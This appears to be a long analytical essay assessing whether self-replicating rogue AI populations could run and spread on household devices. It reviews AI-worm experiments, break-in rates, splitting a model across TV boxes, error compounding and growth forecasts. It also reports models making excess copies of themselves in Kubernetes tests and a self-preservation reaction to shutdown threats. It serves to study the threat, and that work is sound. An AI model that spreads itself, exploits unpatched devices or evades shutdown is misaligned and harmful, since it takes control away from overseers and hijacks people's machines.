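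Only five of the 33 machines, about one in seven, were meant to have GPUs. A copy on any other machine relied on one of those five to run the model and used its own host mainly to reach further targets. With this design, even a cheap TV box could take part in an attack while a more powerful machine ran the model. But the population would still need enough machines that can run the model. By the estimates in the previous section, connected gadgets outnumber the household computers that could comfortably run a leading small model by a thousand to one or more.

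The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. It might have taken even longer without the shared pool, because starting from a single GPU would have been a bottleneck. By comparison, WannaCry, a conventional worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017.

Two other findings are relevant to whether a population could last for months. Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm used public security notices to gain full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A population that runs one fixed set of weights might therefore not become obsolete as owners repair older flaws. The worm also changed its own code several times after failed attempts, so copies could come to differ, which is necessary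 for selection of better survivors. The study does not show that the altered copies spread any better.

A second Fudan study, also from June 2026, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested the break-in step with more models and more targets. It tested 19 models against 300 servers and gave them only each server's address. Every server ran one vulnerable service alongside one or three secure ones, so a model had to find the weak one. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, and models with stronger general capabilities succeeded more often. For the strongest models, most failures came from limited tools or from using them badly, rather than from poor reasoning. The test ended once a model could run commands on the server, so it did not measure copying.

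### Were the targets too easy?

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, accepts that AI-driven spreading is a real and growing ability. But in Goldman's article he objects that the Toronto worm attacked intentionally vulnerable machines in a controlled environment. He says real companies have monitoring, login barriers, other defences and ordinary operational friction, which could change the outcome considerably.

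The researchers largely concede that their targets were easier to attack than real networks. In the test by Guan and colleagues, every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or any other security product. Every machine could also connect to every other, which they describe as a worst case. The targets that Air and colleagues built also had no defensive layers, and they stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. Luo and colleagues add that real networks often contain decoy machines to catch intruders.

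Palisade's best response to the objection that its test target was easy is that models are improving quickly. On the same target, the success rate for Claude models rose from 6% with Opus 4 (May 2025) to 16% with Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 81% with Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never succeeded, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 13% of runs. Palisade argues that if this continues, the easy target is only a temporary limitation of the tests.

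That doesn't really answer O'Reilly, because the Claude models' whole gain came in the installation stage. They got much better at moving a model and making it run, which would help on any machine a population managed to enter. But they took control of this easy target in nearly every run from the start, so their results can't show whether they also got better at entering defended machines. The small Qwen models did improve at breaking in, from 36% of runs for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 81% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but their target was also undefended.

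Guan and colleagues argue instead that the limits of their prototype are not limits on the threat. They deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect. They also found that persistence made up for weak individual attempts, since several copies could return to a difficult machine until one got in. But nobody was defending the network during the week of the test, and on a monitored network each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to catch the worm.

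Building an AI worm still takes technical expertise, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, although Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, suspects that time to prepare defences is running out. For a rogue population, that expertise would have to come from either the person who released it or the model.

O'Reilly's objection was about companies and applies less well to homes. A family has no security team to notice failed logins, so the test networks may resemble home networks in that respect. But the Palisade targets all ran web applications, and the Fudan targets ran network services that anyone with the address could contact. A gaming PC usually exposes neither to the internet, so it may be hard to reach even if it is badly defended.

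### What carries over to household machines

None of these experiments used a household machine, though Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since studied replication without datacenters. The case for extending the results to household machines rests mostly on model size. Air and colleagues point out that two of the models that copied themselves, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, are below the 40B limit that Epoch AI uses for the best gaming card, but both would have to be compressed to fit on one. The model in the Toronto study had already been compressed to fit on its 80 GB card, so it may be too big for a gaming PC.

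The causes of failure in the Palisade experiments count against a rogue AI population on home computers more than the success rates count in its favor. Agents ran out of context even on datacenter GPUs with the work divided in two, and a gaming GPU has much less memory for context. Transfers timed out even between servers with fast connections, and home connections are slower, especially for uploads. A 4-bit model partly offsets the slower connection because its file is smaller.

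Another difference is that the servers in the four-country chain all ran Linux, while most gaming PCs run Windows. Guan and colleagues found that their worm handled Windows less well. Gaining full control of a Windows machine was among the categories with success rates between 34% and 49%, while the two best categories had rates of 63% and 72%. They attribute this partly to the model's training data, which mostly covers managing Windows through menus rather than typed commands.

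Newer models may close some of this gap. Qwen3.8 27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B, which now lead among household-sized models, are newer than any model in the Palisade tests. Those tests included two 35B models, one generation apart, that used the same hardware. The older one made no working copies, and the newer one made four in 31 runs.

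## Can a model run and spread on household devices?

In October, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tested parts of the process by which small models might set themselves up on cheap smart devices, such as ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, and spread from one to the next. The study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), is the most direct test so far of the argument about household machines. Several parts worked, but no model both ran on household devices and spread between them.

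The study contains three experiments, which used different models on different hardware:

| Experiment | Model | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Qwen3.5-9B, installing Llama3.1-8B | Nine types of hardware | Got inference running on eight types |
| Splitting | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 15 Android TV boxes | Produced 0.39 tokens per second |
| Spreading | GLM-5.2, running on a separate server | Eight cloud machines imitating Android devices | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

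### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

Household devices vary far more than rented GPU servers in processor, operating system and memory. An agent that reaches an unfamiliar device has to identify it, install software that can run a model there, and get the model to produce output. The writer of an ordinary worm has to prepare for each type of device in advance. Zhou and Freeman think an AI worm could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices by itself, and their 9B model managed this on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

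According to the security company Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B installed an older model, Llama3.1-8B, rather than a copy of itself. The two models are about the same size, so this was probably about as hard as installing its own copy would have been. But Llama3.1-8B, which came out in 2024 and is a much weaker agent, would then have to make the next copy. The Claude models in the Palisade experiments had the same limitation when they installed a Qwen model.

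The figure of eight out of nine also refers to hardware types, and individual attempts failed much more often. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in about 45% of attempts in the first generation. When the researchers let each generation leave notes for later ones, the success rate rose to as high as 84% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

The notes may be the experiment's most important result, because they could let a population get better at installing itself without retraining. They are only text, so a harness can carry them. If installation were the only obstacle, going from 45% to 84% would nearly double *b*, the number of new copies that each copy makes in a month. Notes would also give copies with identical weights a way to differ, which selection requires. However, 84% was the best result and may not be sustained, and a mistaken note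 could spread as easily as a useful one.

Red Code reports no measurable improvement when Qwen3.5-9B had access to Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser. Perhaps the small model mostly knew what to do but made mistakes while doing it. If so, a population on household devices would gain little from consulting a better model elsewhere, though a test like this might not detect a modest benefit.

The fourth premise of the household argument is that a model small enough for consumer hardware can do everything persistence requires. The experiment supports part of this premise by showing that a 9B model can often meet one of the requirements, installing a model on a new device.

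### One model across 15 TV boxes

For the splitting experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 TV boxes at about $55 each, or $825 in total. Each box had 4 GB of memory. Gemma4-26B-A4B takes up 13 GB at 4 bits per parameter, too much for one box, so they connected the boxes and gave each one a piece of the model.

The usual way to divide a model is by layers. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, does a calculation with its own parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. After the last layer, the model picks a token. No layer needs another layer's parameters, so different devices can hold different parts of the stack.

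Suppose a model has 30 layers and runs on 15 boxes, with two layers on each. To produce one token:

1. The first box runs layers 1 and 2 and sends the result to the second box.
2. The second box runs layers 3 and 4 and sends its result to the third, and so on down the line.
3. The fifteenth box runs layers 29 and 30 and picks the token.
4. The token goes back to the first box, and the process starts again.

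Each device keeps its share of the weights and passes on only a few thousand numbers (several kilobytes) per token, so even a slow connection can carry them. Engineers can also split every layer across all the devices, which lets the devices work at the same time. But the devices then have to exchange results many times per token, which is why datacenters that do this have very fast links between their chips.

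Splitting a model by layers gives it more memory but doesn't make it faster. The boxes work one after another, and the first box can't start on the next token until the last box has finished the current one, so 14 of the 15 boxes are idle at any moment. Because passing results along takes time, the 15 boxes together are somewhat slower than a single TV box with enough memory would be.

At 0.39 tokens per second, each token took about 2.6 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per box. Reading the weights probably accounts for only a small part of this. Gemma4-26B-A4B uses about 4B parameters per token, which is 2 GB at 4 bits. If a cheap box reads 5 GB per second, which is a guess, the reading takes 0.4 seconds across all the boxes. The rest of the time would come from slow processors, handovers between boxes and inefficient software, so better software might help quite a lot. The boxes could also work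 on several tasks at once, each at a different point in the line, which would raise total output but would not finish any one task sooner.

An RTX 4090 runs the same model at 40 to 50 tokens per second, more than 100 times as fast as the TV boxes. In one test task, Qwen3.8 27B wrote 110,000 tokens, which would take the TV boxes more than three days to generate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that the researchers expect each new copy to take a day or more.

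Placing the boxes in different homes would not slow the model much. If each handover over the internet added 50 milliseconds, 15 handovers would add 0.75 seconds per token, and the speed would fall from 0.39 to about 0.3 tokens per second.

Reliability is a bigger problem, because the model stops if any one box is missing. If each box is switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available together only 46% of the time. Keeping each piece of the model on two boxes would raise that to 96%, but each copy of the model would then need 30 boxes and software that can switch between them. People often turn off televisions and unplug devices, so a copy spread over many homes would need constant repair.

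A single device with 4 GB of memory can run a much smaller model on its own. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes putting a 1B version of Google's Gemma 3 on a small home computer with that much memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second, 33 times as fast as the 15 TV boxes, while the computer kept doing its usual job. It followed three simple rules and produced a correct command for the kitchen light. It then produced a command for a garage light, which was not among the three devices its instructions said it could control.

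Saxton also had a 4B version of the model ready, but it needed about 3.6 GB and the computer had only 3 GB to spare. This was one evening's test with six prompts, but it gives a fair idea of the choice between running a weak model quickly on one cheap device and running a better model very slowly across many.

The TV box experiment strengthens the first premise, that a capable model fits on consumer hardware. Splitting a model across devices gets around the memory limit of a single device, so some of the billions of weak devices might be useful after all. But 4 GB is at the top of the range for cheap TV boxes, and a model split across smaller ones would need more of them and stop more often. The researchers also set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment provides no evidence that a model could gather 15 suitable devices and arrange itself across them.

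### Spreading between imitation devices

The spreading experiment used eight cloud machines behind a firewall. Each ran an Android emulator, which is software that imitates an Android device. The researchers placed a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them, and set up a working AI model on each.

GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the whole cycle, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of reaching every machine is wide, from about 28% to over 99%. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

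Zhou and Freeman left the emulated devices open, with no login, so they did not test whether the worm could break in. They describe their result as an upper bound on success in the real world. Reuters also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The experiment therefore can't support the second premise, that consumer machines are numerous and poorly guarded. The history of ordinary malware provides better evidence for that premise. Stanciuc mentions Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. An unlocked TV box is a plausible target, but some devices in a real home would still be locked.

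A more serious limit is that GLM-5.2, the model directing the worm, ran on a separate server throughout because the emulated devices were too small to run it. Turning off that server would have stopped the spread, however many devices the worm had reached. A household population is supposed to lack such a central off switch, so the experiment doesn't support the third premise either.

GLM-5.2 could not realistically move onto TV boxes. At 4 bits, its weights take up 372 GB. If each box had 3 GB free, which is generous, one copy would need 124 boxes. The model also uses 40B parameters per token, ten times as many as Gemma4-26B-A4B. If the time per token grew in proportion, each token would take about 26 seconds, and a task of 110,000 tokens would take about a month.

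So in October, the open-weight model that could spread was too big for household devices, and the models small enough to run on them could not complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate, but they call this a rough estimate.

The emulated devices were also easier hosts than real ones for reasons unrelated to security. The cloud machines they ran on have good processors and fast, stable connections, and nobody unplugs them. A real TV box might go offline halfway through an installation that takes a day.

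Zhou and Freeman point out that a new copy on a household device could download its weights from a public website instead of waiting for them to upload over another home's slow connection. This is faster for most homes, but the population would then depend on the company that runs the website to keep the file available.

### Was this self-replication?

The study drew criticism within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the server operating system Rocky Linux, wrote on X that the experiments demonstrated no self-replication, hacking or agency. As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, which had explicit instructions to spread, and that the researchers had deliberately left the devices open. In his view, they had engineered the experiment to succeed, and it still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed. The Dispute Index lists similar objections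 from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register.

Kurtzer is right that no model in the study copied itself. Qwen3.5-9B installed a different model, the researchers themselves installed Gemma on the TV boxes, and GLM-5.2 never left its server. Zhou and Freeman largely concede this. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Their title also says only that models "may be capable" of replicating without a datacenter, but many readers will have understood it as a stronger claim.

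He is also right that there was no hacking. Air et al. and Guan et al. did test hacking, but their successful break-ins used larger models on datacenter GPUs, mostly against servers with planted weaknesses. Nobody has shown a 9B model doing the same from a TV box, so combining their results with Anthropic's doesn't show that the whole process works.

The objection that the model was instructed to spread matters less here, since a population that somebody released on purpose can be just as viable. The instructions do mean that the study provides no evidence about whether a model would start spreading on its own initiative.

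The experiment was engineered to succeed, which weakens GLM-5.2's result but makes the failures of the smaller open-weight models more informative. They had the same open devices and clear instructions, and none of them completed the cycle. Real homes would be harder. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that household-sized models could not yet sustain a population in October 2026, though some headlines presented it as showing nearly the opposite.

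The case for publishing anyway is that defenders would have no time to prepare if researchers waited until a complete replicator worked. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Testing the parts separately also lets researchers find out how close a complete replicator is without building one.

That is a good reason to run such experiments, but it doesn't establish that the threat is only months away. The smaller models could already do many of the steps but still failed at the whole process, so success at individual steps doesn't guarantee that a model can replicate. A more convincing test would repeat the spreading experiment with the directing model running on the devices themselves. At the speed of the TV boxes, each trial would take days, and it would show whether a copy can finish making another one before someone turns the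 device off.

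## Are models that small able to keep themselves going?

A viable population must keep replacing its losses for months, which takes much more than one successful copy. The fourth premise of the household argument is that a model small enough for consumer hardware can do everything this requires. The evidence doesn't support that premise yet, but small models are improving fast enough that it could become true in 2027.

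### What lasting for months requires

Beyond making a copy that works, a population needs at least four skills:

- Repairing faults. Programs crash, disks fill up and updates break things. A copy has to notice that something is wrong and fix it with nobody to ask.
- Coping with unfamiliar machines. Each new host may have a different processor, operating system and amount of free memory.
- Replacing lost hosts. Copies have to find new machines, get onto them and set up there at least as often as old hosts disappear.
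- Adapting when defenders respond. If a manufacturer closes the flaw that copies have been using, they have to find another way in.

Researchers have tested some of these skills much more than others. The 9B model in Zhou and Freeman's study handled most kinds of hardware, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built spread through a network for a week. But nobody on that network was cleaning machines or repairing flaws, so the test shows little about whether the worm could replace lost hosts or adapt to a defender.

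In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best frontier models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access to it. Those models are out of date, but models that run on consumer hardware trail the frontier by roughly a year, so the finding may describe today's small models fairly well.

Mistakes in repair are worse than mistakes in copying. A copy that fails to install itself on another machine can try again, but one that breaks its own host stops running. Suppose each copy changes something on its host once a day and one change in a hundred is fatal. After 30 days, 26% of copies will have been lost to their own repairs, even if no owner or defender intervenes. If one change in a thousand is fatal, the loss is only 3%. A good harness would leave few repair decisions to the model, because ordinary software can restart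 a crashed program without one.

### How small errors add up

If a job takes *n* steps in a row, and each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of finishing the job is

*p*^*n*

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 steps right in a row. At 99%, the chance rises to 82%, though the difference of four percentage points per step is hard to notice in a short test. Over 100 steps, even a model that is 99% reliable at each step has only a 37% chance of getting them all right.

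METR measures something similar with its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. If errors come at a steady rate, a model with a one-hour time horizon will complete a six-hour task 1.6% of the time.

Retries help a lot if the model detects its mistakes. A model that is 95% reliable on each step, detects every failure and retries the step once will finish the twenty-step job 95% of the time instead of 36%. If it detects only half of its failures, it will finish 59% of the time.

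Small models are rather bad at noticing their own mistakes. Guan and colleagues found that models able to run on a single datacenter GPU repeated attempts that had already failed, lost track of earlier discoveries, and wrote code with errors. A model working freely from a single instruction soon fills its context with the output of its own commands and loses sight of the goal. The researchers therefore moved much of the checking into the harness, which divides the job into stages, confirms that each is complete before starting the next, and makes the model abandon an approach that keeps failing.

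These results suggest that a harness can supply much of the reliability that a small model lacks. But people designed that harness, and someone who released a population on purpose could provide one too. A model that started spreading on its own initiative would have to use the harness it already had or write a better one.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent. Copies of the same weights tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, and retrying doesn't help with a mistake the model always makes. Errors can also cluster in one step, which makes them easier to fix. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control of the target in 30 of 47 runs, but the second agent, which did the copying, found the model's files in only about 12 of those. Nine runs ended with a working copy. If the second agent had always found the files and the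 later steps had gone as well as before, the success rate would have been about 48% instead of 19%.

### What checking costs on slow hardware

Checks and retries use tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that each step takes 2,000 tokens and each check another 1,000. A twenty-step job with checks and an occasional retry would then take about 63,000 tokens. A gaming card that produces 35 tokens per second would finish it in half an hour, but the 15 linked TV boxes, at 0.39 tokens per second, would need 45 hours.

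Skipping the checks would take more time than it saved. A model that detects a mistake only at the end and then starts again needs 2.8 attempts on average, or about 112,000 tokens, which takes 80 hours on the TV boxes.

These numbers are in the same range as Anthropic's. Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) gives the researchers' estimates that setting up a model once with unoptimized software takes 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B-A4B and 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, Qwen3.5-9B would need two and a half to five days for each working installation at its first-generation success rate of 45%. At the 84% it reached with notes, the time would fall to between one and a half and two and a half days.

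Agents also read far more than they write. Artificial Analysis recorded 9.87 billion input tokens and 128 million output tokens for Qwen3.8 27B on the Intelligence Index, or 77 tokens read for each one written. Most of the input is probably repeated text, because an agent's whole context goes back into the model at every step. A cache avoids reprocessing that text, but cheap devices have little memory to spare for one. Estimates based only on writing speed are therefore somewhat optimistic for weak hardware.

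A population can survive a high failure rate if each attempt to make a new copy takes little time. To offset a 30% monthly loss, each copy needs to make an average of only 0.3 new copies a month. A gaming PC has time for hundreds of half-hour attempts in a month, so poor reliability might not matter much, provided that failures don't attract attention. A group of TV boxes has time for perhaps ten attempts a month.

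### The gap on long tasks

Few benchmarks test whether a model can keep a job on track for a long time. Vending-Bench 2 does this by having a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists a result of $463, less than the starting balance, for a version of a household-sized model that Alibaba runs on its own servers. The best model of any size made $16,843. A population that takes over machines doesn't need to run a business, but it does need to remember what it has done and recover from bad decisions.

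The gap also shows up on broader measures:

| Measure | Household-sized model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Qwen 3.5 Flash: $463 | $16,843 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 144 | 173 |
| Intelligence Index, April 2026 | Qwen3.5 27B: 42 | 57 |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | Qwen4-35B-A3B: 25 | 58 |

The first two rows are a little unfair to small models, since Qwen 3.5 Flash came out in February and the best scores are more recent. Qwen 3.6 Flash, from April, is a closer match in time. It scored 144.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), against 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June, according to figures Epoch AI published in August. That 16-point gap is twice the average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI reports between the best open-weight models of any size and the frontier.

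Part of the difference is knowledge. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models under 32B recall facts less well than larger ones and can't compensate by reasoning for longer. Guan and colleagues suspect that missing knowledge, more than poor reasoning, explains why small models did badly in earlier security tests. Missing knowledge is probably the easiest weakness to fix, because a copy with an internet connection can look things up, but it is less clear that this would help a model recognize that its plan has gone wrong.

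Some evidence points the other way. Qwen3.8 27B scores 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, and leads the models in its comparison group at using a computer, according to Qubrid, a company that sells access to AI models. But the SWE-bench score comes from the model's developer, and the same model scored only 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. The lower score deserves more weight because command-line work is much closer to what a rogue copy would routinely have to do.

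### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman use the ECI to forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year. As Huxiu explains, they took a series of open-weight models with up to 30B parameters and fitted a straight line to their scores over time. The line rises by about 13.7 points a year, and they extended it until it reached GLM-5.2's score.

The arithmetic is

years to wait = (target score − current score) ÷ points gained per year

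and Epoch AI's August scores give a similar answer. GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 and Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.1, a difference of 8.6 points. At 13.7 points a year, small models should close it in about seven and a half months, which would be October 2026.

The line has an R² of 0.95, meaning that it accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. A fit this close is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the series of models, and almost any series that rises steadily will lie close to a straight line. A good fit to past models also doesn't guarantee that the next ones will follow the line.

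Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. It estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. A forecast that extended the slower trend from April 2024 would have been about 13 points too low two years later, which is nearly a year of progress at the new rate. Progress in small models could speed up or slow down too.

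The target is also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GLM-5.2 is 149.0 to 159.7, which at 13.7 points a year puts the date anywhere from July 2026 to April 2027. The true range of dates is probably narrower, since an error in the scale would shift both models' scores in the same direction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also describes a new statistical method for the index, so scores from before and after the switch may not be comparable.

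A bigger problem is that the ECI may not predict the ability to replicate at all. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models can score low while being very capable in their own field. A small model trained mainly for agent work might therefore pass the spreading test well before its ECI reached 152.7, while one trained mainly for exams might fail it even at that score. The GLM family shows how little the index can reveal. GLM-5.2 scored only two points above its predecessor, GLM-5.1, a gain that the line for small models would cover in less than two months. Yet Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes the newer model as crossing a threshold in practical usefulness.

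Even if a small model passed the spreading test, it would have shown very little of the repair and adaptation it would need to survive for months.

### Has a small model already caught up?

By August, the small model Qwen3.8 27B was only one point behind GLM-5.2 on one measure, the Intelligence Index, with a score of 52, according to *Qwen 3.8 27B Matches GPT-5.6 Luna on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, a forum discussion started by anana_, a commenter gives 38 for the previous version, Qwen3.6 27B, which had been the highest score for a model of its size. With a 14-point jump between versions, progress doesn't look very linear.

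This looks premature given the results on version 5 of the index, whose long agent tasks are closer to what a model would have to do to keep itself going. On that version, even Qwen4-35B-A3B, currently the best model that runs on household hardware, scores seven or eight points below the best open-weight models.

So a household-sized model may match or nearly match GLM-5.2 in general ability, but probably not yet in its ability as an agent. Researchers could settle this by giving Qwen3.8 27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B the same spreading test, but none appears to have published such a result by early December. Both models are newer than the ones that failed in Anthropic's other experiments, so a success would not be very surprising.

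### Defenders have better models

If a household-sized model reaches that level, defenders will have much stronger models. Small models gain 13.7 points a year and frontier models gain 14, so small models keep pace but don't catch up. In February 2026, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro had 11 months earlier. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by autumn. That was about 13 points above GLM-5.2.

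The moving-target objection is that a frontier model could have found any flaw a 27B model could find, and months earlier, so defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair it first. AI companies have a further advantage because they have models that nobody else can use. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that an internal Anthropic model scores 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for the best public model. These scores are on a different scale from Epoch AI's. Defenders can also repair flaws quickly now that AI writes so much software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase.

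Experience up to October fits the objection. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins so far, so the break-ins had done no major damage. He added that this was "borrowed time" and would end eventually.

A repair protects only the devices that receive it, which weakens the objection. Owners may leave a router, camera or TV box unchecked for years, and updates for such devices often come late, as Huxiu points out. Even organizations with technical staff can be slow to install updates. Guan and colleagues note that a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry had been available for months when the worm struck in 2017.

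Better defenders can make matters worse for devices like these. When someone finds and repairs a flaw, the manufacturer usually publishes a notice about it, and the worm that Guan and colleagues tested could use such notices. A small model doesn't need to be able to discover a flaw if a frontier model has already found it and the notice is public. As defenders find more flaws, the number of known flaws on devices that nobody updates grows.

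The objection therefore holds for targets that are kept up to date, since a small model that stays a year behind the defenders will find those flaws already fixed. But the defenders' lead doesn't protect a neglected device, because it doesn't get fixes while small models improve by 13.7 points a year.

The machines that get regular security updates are mostly the ones that would be useful to a rogue AI population. Windows installs these updates automatically by default, so a gaming PC with a 24 GB card is likely to have recent fixes, while a TV box may have had none since it left the factory. The moving-target objection is therefore fairly strong against a population of 27B models on gaming PCs. It is weak against one on TV boxes, but each copy there would have to use a much smaller model or run very slowly.

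A population also falls behind if it keeps the weights it started with. When Qwen 3.5 Flash came out in February 2026, it ranked 28th of the 165 models that Epoch AI tracked, and it has since dropped to 106th of 248. To benefit from improvements in small models, copies would have to replace their weights with a newer model's every few months, and each replacement could break a working host.

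## Which AI systems would gain from running on consumer machines?

How much a rogue population gains from household machines depends on how it begins. There are four main ways it could:

- A person deliberately releases a small open-weight model as an agent.
- A small open-weight model starts copying itself on its own initiative.
- A frontier model escapes from its developer.
- An agent copies only its instructions and memory, and rents inference from an AI company.

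### Releasing a small model on purpose

Deliberate release is the easiest way to start a population. Anyone can download the weights, so nobody has to steal them. The model also doesn't have to try to escape on its own, because the person who releases it writes the instructions and each copy passes them on. In the four-country chain of copies, every new copy of Qwen3.6-27B received the prompt that Air and colleagues had written for the first one. They estimate that renting a suitable chip costs $1 to $2 an hour, and expect people with few resources may soon be able to release self-copying agents.

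AI companies can refuse requests or limit how many a customer makes, but Guan and colleagues point out that these controls don't affect a model that runs on captured machines. Their worm used a small model to avoid such controls, since a frontier model needs too much hardware to run without its provider.

Someone could start the first copy of a rogue AI on a rented server and close the account the next day. Its other copies would then need other hosts, and a model that runs on gaming PCs has millions more potential hosts than one that needs datacenter chips.

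However, most people with a reason to release such an agent would want to keep control of it. Air and colleagues mention intelligence collection, sanctions evasion and keeping access to networks after a break-in, and a gang gets none of these from copies that don't follow its instructions. So a released population becomes rogue only if its owner loses control or never wanted any. Some people seem to want uncontrolled agents. In *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax mentions a project called Automaton, whose creator likes the idea of releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, tried unsuccessfully to explain why this was a bad idea.

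### Would a small model start copying itself?

A population could also begin without anyone intending it. How likely this is depends on a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive test of this propensity.

The agents ran in a test cluster that used Kubernetes, software that companies use to start, stop and copy programs across many servers. Each agent was a program in the cluster and had permission to create copies of itself. In one task, the load on the agent's service rose, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. The instructions did not mention copying. Each model attempted each task ten times.

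The main measure was the overuse rate:

overuse rate = trials in which the agent made more copies than the task needed ÷ all trials

The researchers report that more than half of the 21 models showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. This is true if making too many copies once in ten trials counts as a pronounced tendency. Fourteen models did so at least once when the load rose, and 11 did when the service was shrinking. Only seven and eight, respectively, did so in at least half of their trials. Three models are also counted twice among the 21, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

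| Model | Overuse when load rose | Overuse when the service was shrinking | Set up a separate service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |

How often the models made too many copies of themselves depended heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 never did so when the load rose but nearly always did when its service was shrinking, and QwQ-32B showed the opposite pattern. A model with a stable tendency to replicate should make too many copies in both tasks.

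The last column shows how often a model escaped the shrinking service by setting up a new, independent one, which was the only lasting remedy. Models with fewer than 40B parameters, the ones that could use household machines, managed this in only one of 90 trials, even though the cluster gave them all the permissions they needed.

The copying served the job the agent had been given, so these results are not good evidence of a lasting goal. In one task, the agent faced a heavy load, which an engineer would normally handle by adding copies, and the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent reached at least three copies. In the other, they told the agent that its primary mission was to keep the service available.

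Many of the extra copies also seem to result from carelessness. Reasoning before acting reduced the overuse rate under load from 100% to 80% for Qwen3-32B and from 70% to 50% for Qwen3-8B. In one trial, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B made a copy, saw no improvement, and stopped to check whether the copy had started working. Without reasoning, the model was more likely to go directly to five copies. Reasoning first would probably not have reduced the copying if the model had been trying to multiply.

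Zhang and colleagues also tested whether threatening an agent affected how often it copied itself. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in nine of ten trials at first, in two when it was forbidden to use cluster resources, and in three when it was also told that failure would lead to its shutdown and replacement. The threat therefore made a difference of one trial, which they interpret as a concerning tendency toward self-preservation. They also write that the Claude models stopped copying themselves entirely when forbidden to use resources, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still doing so in all ten trials.

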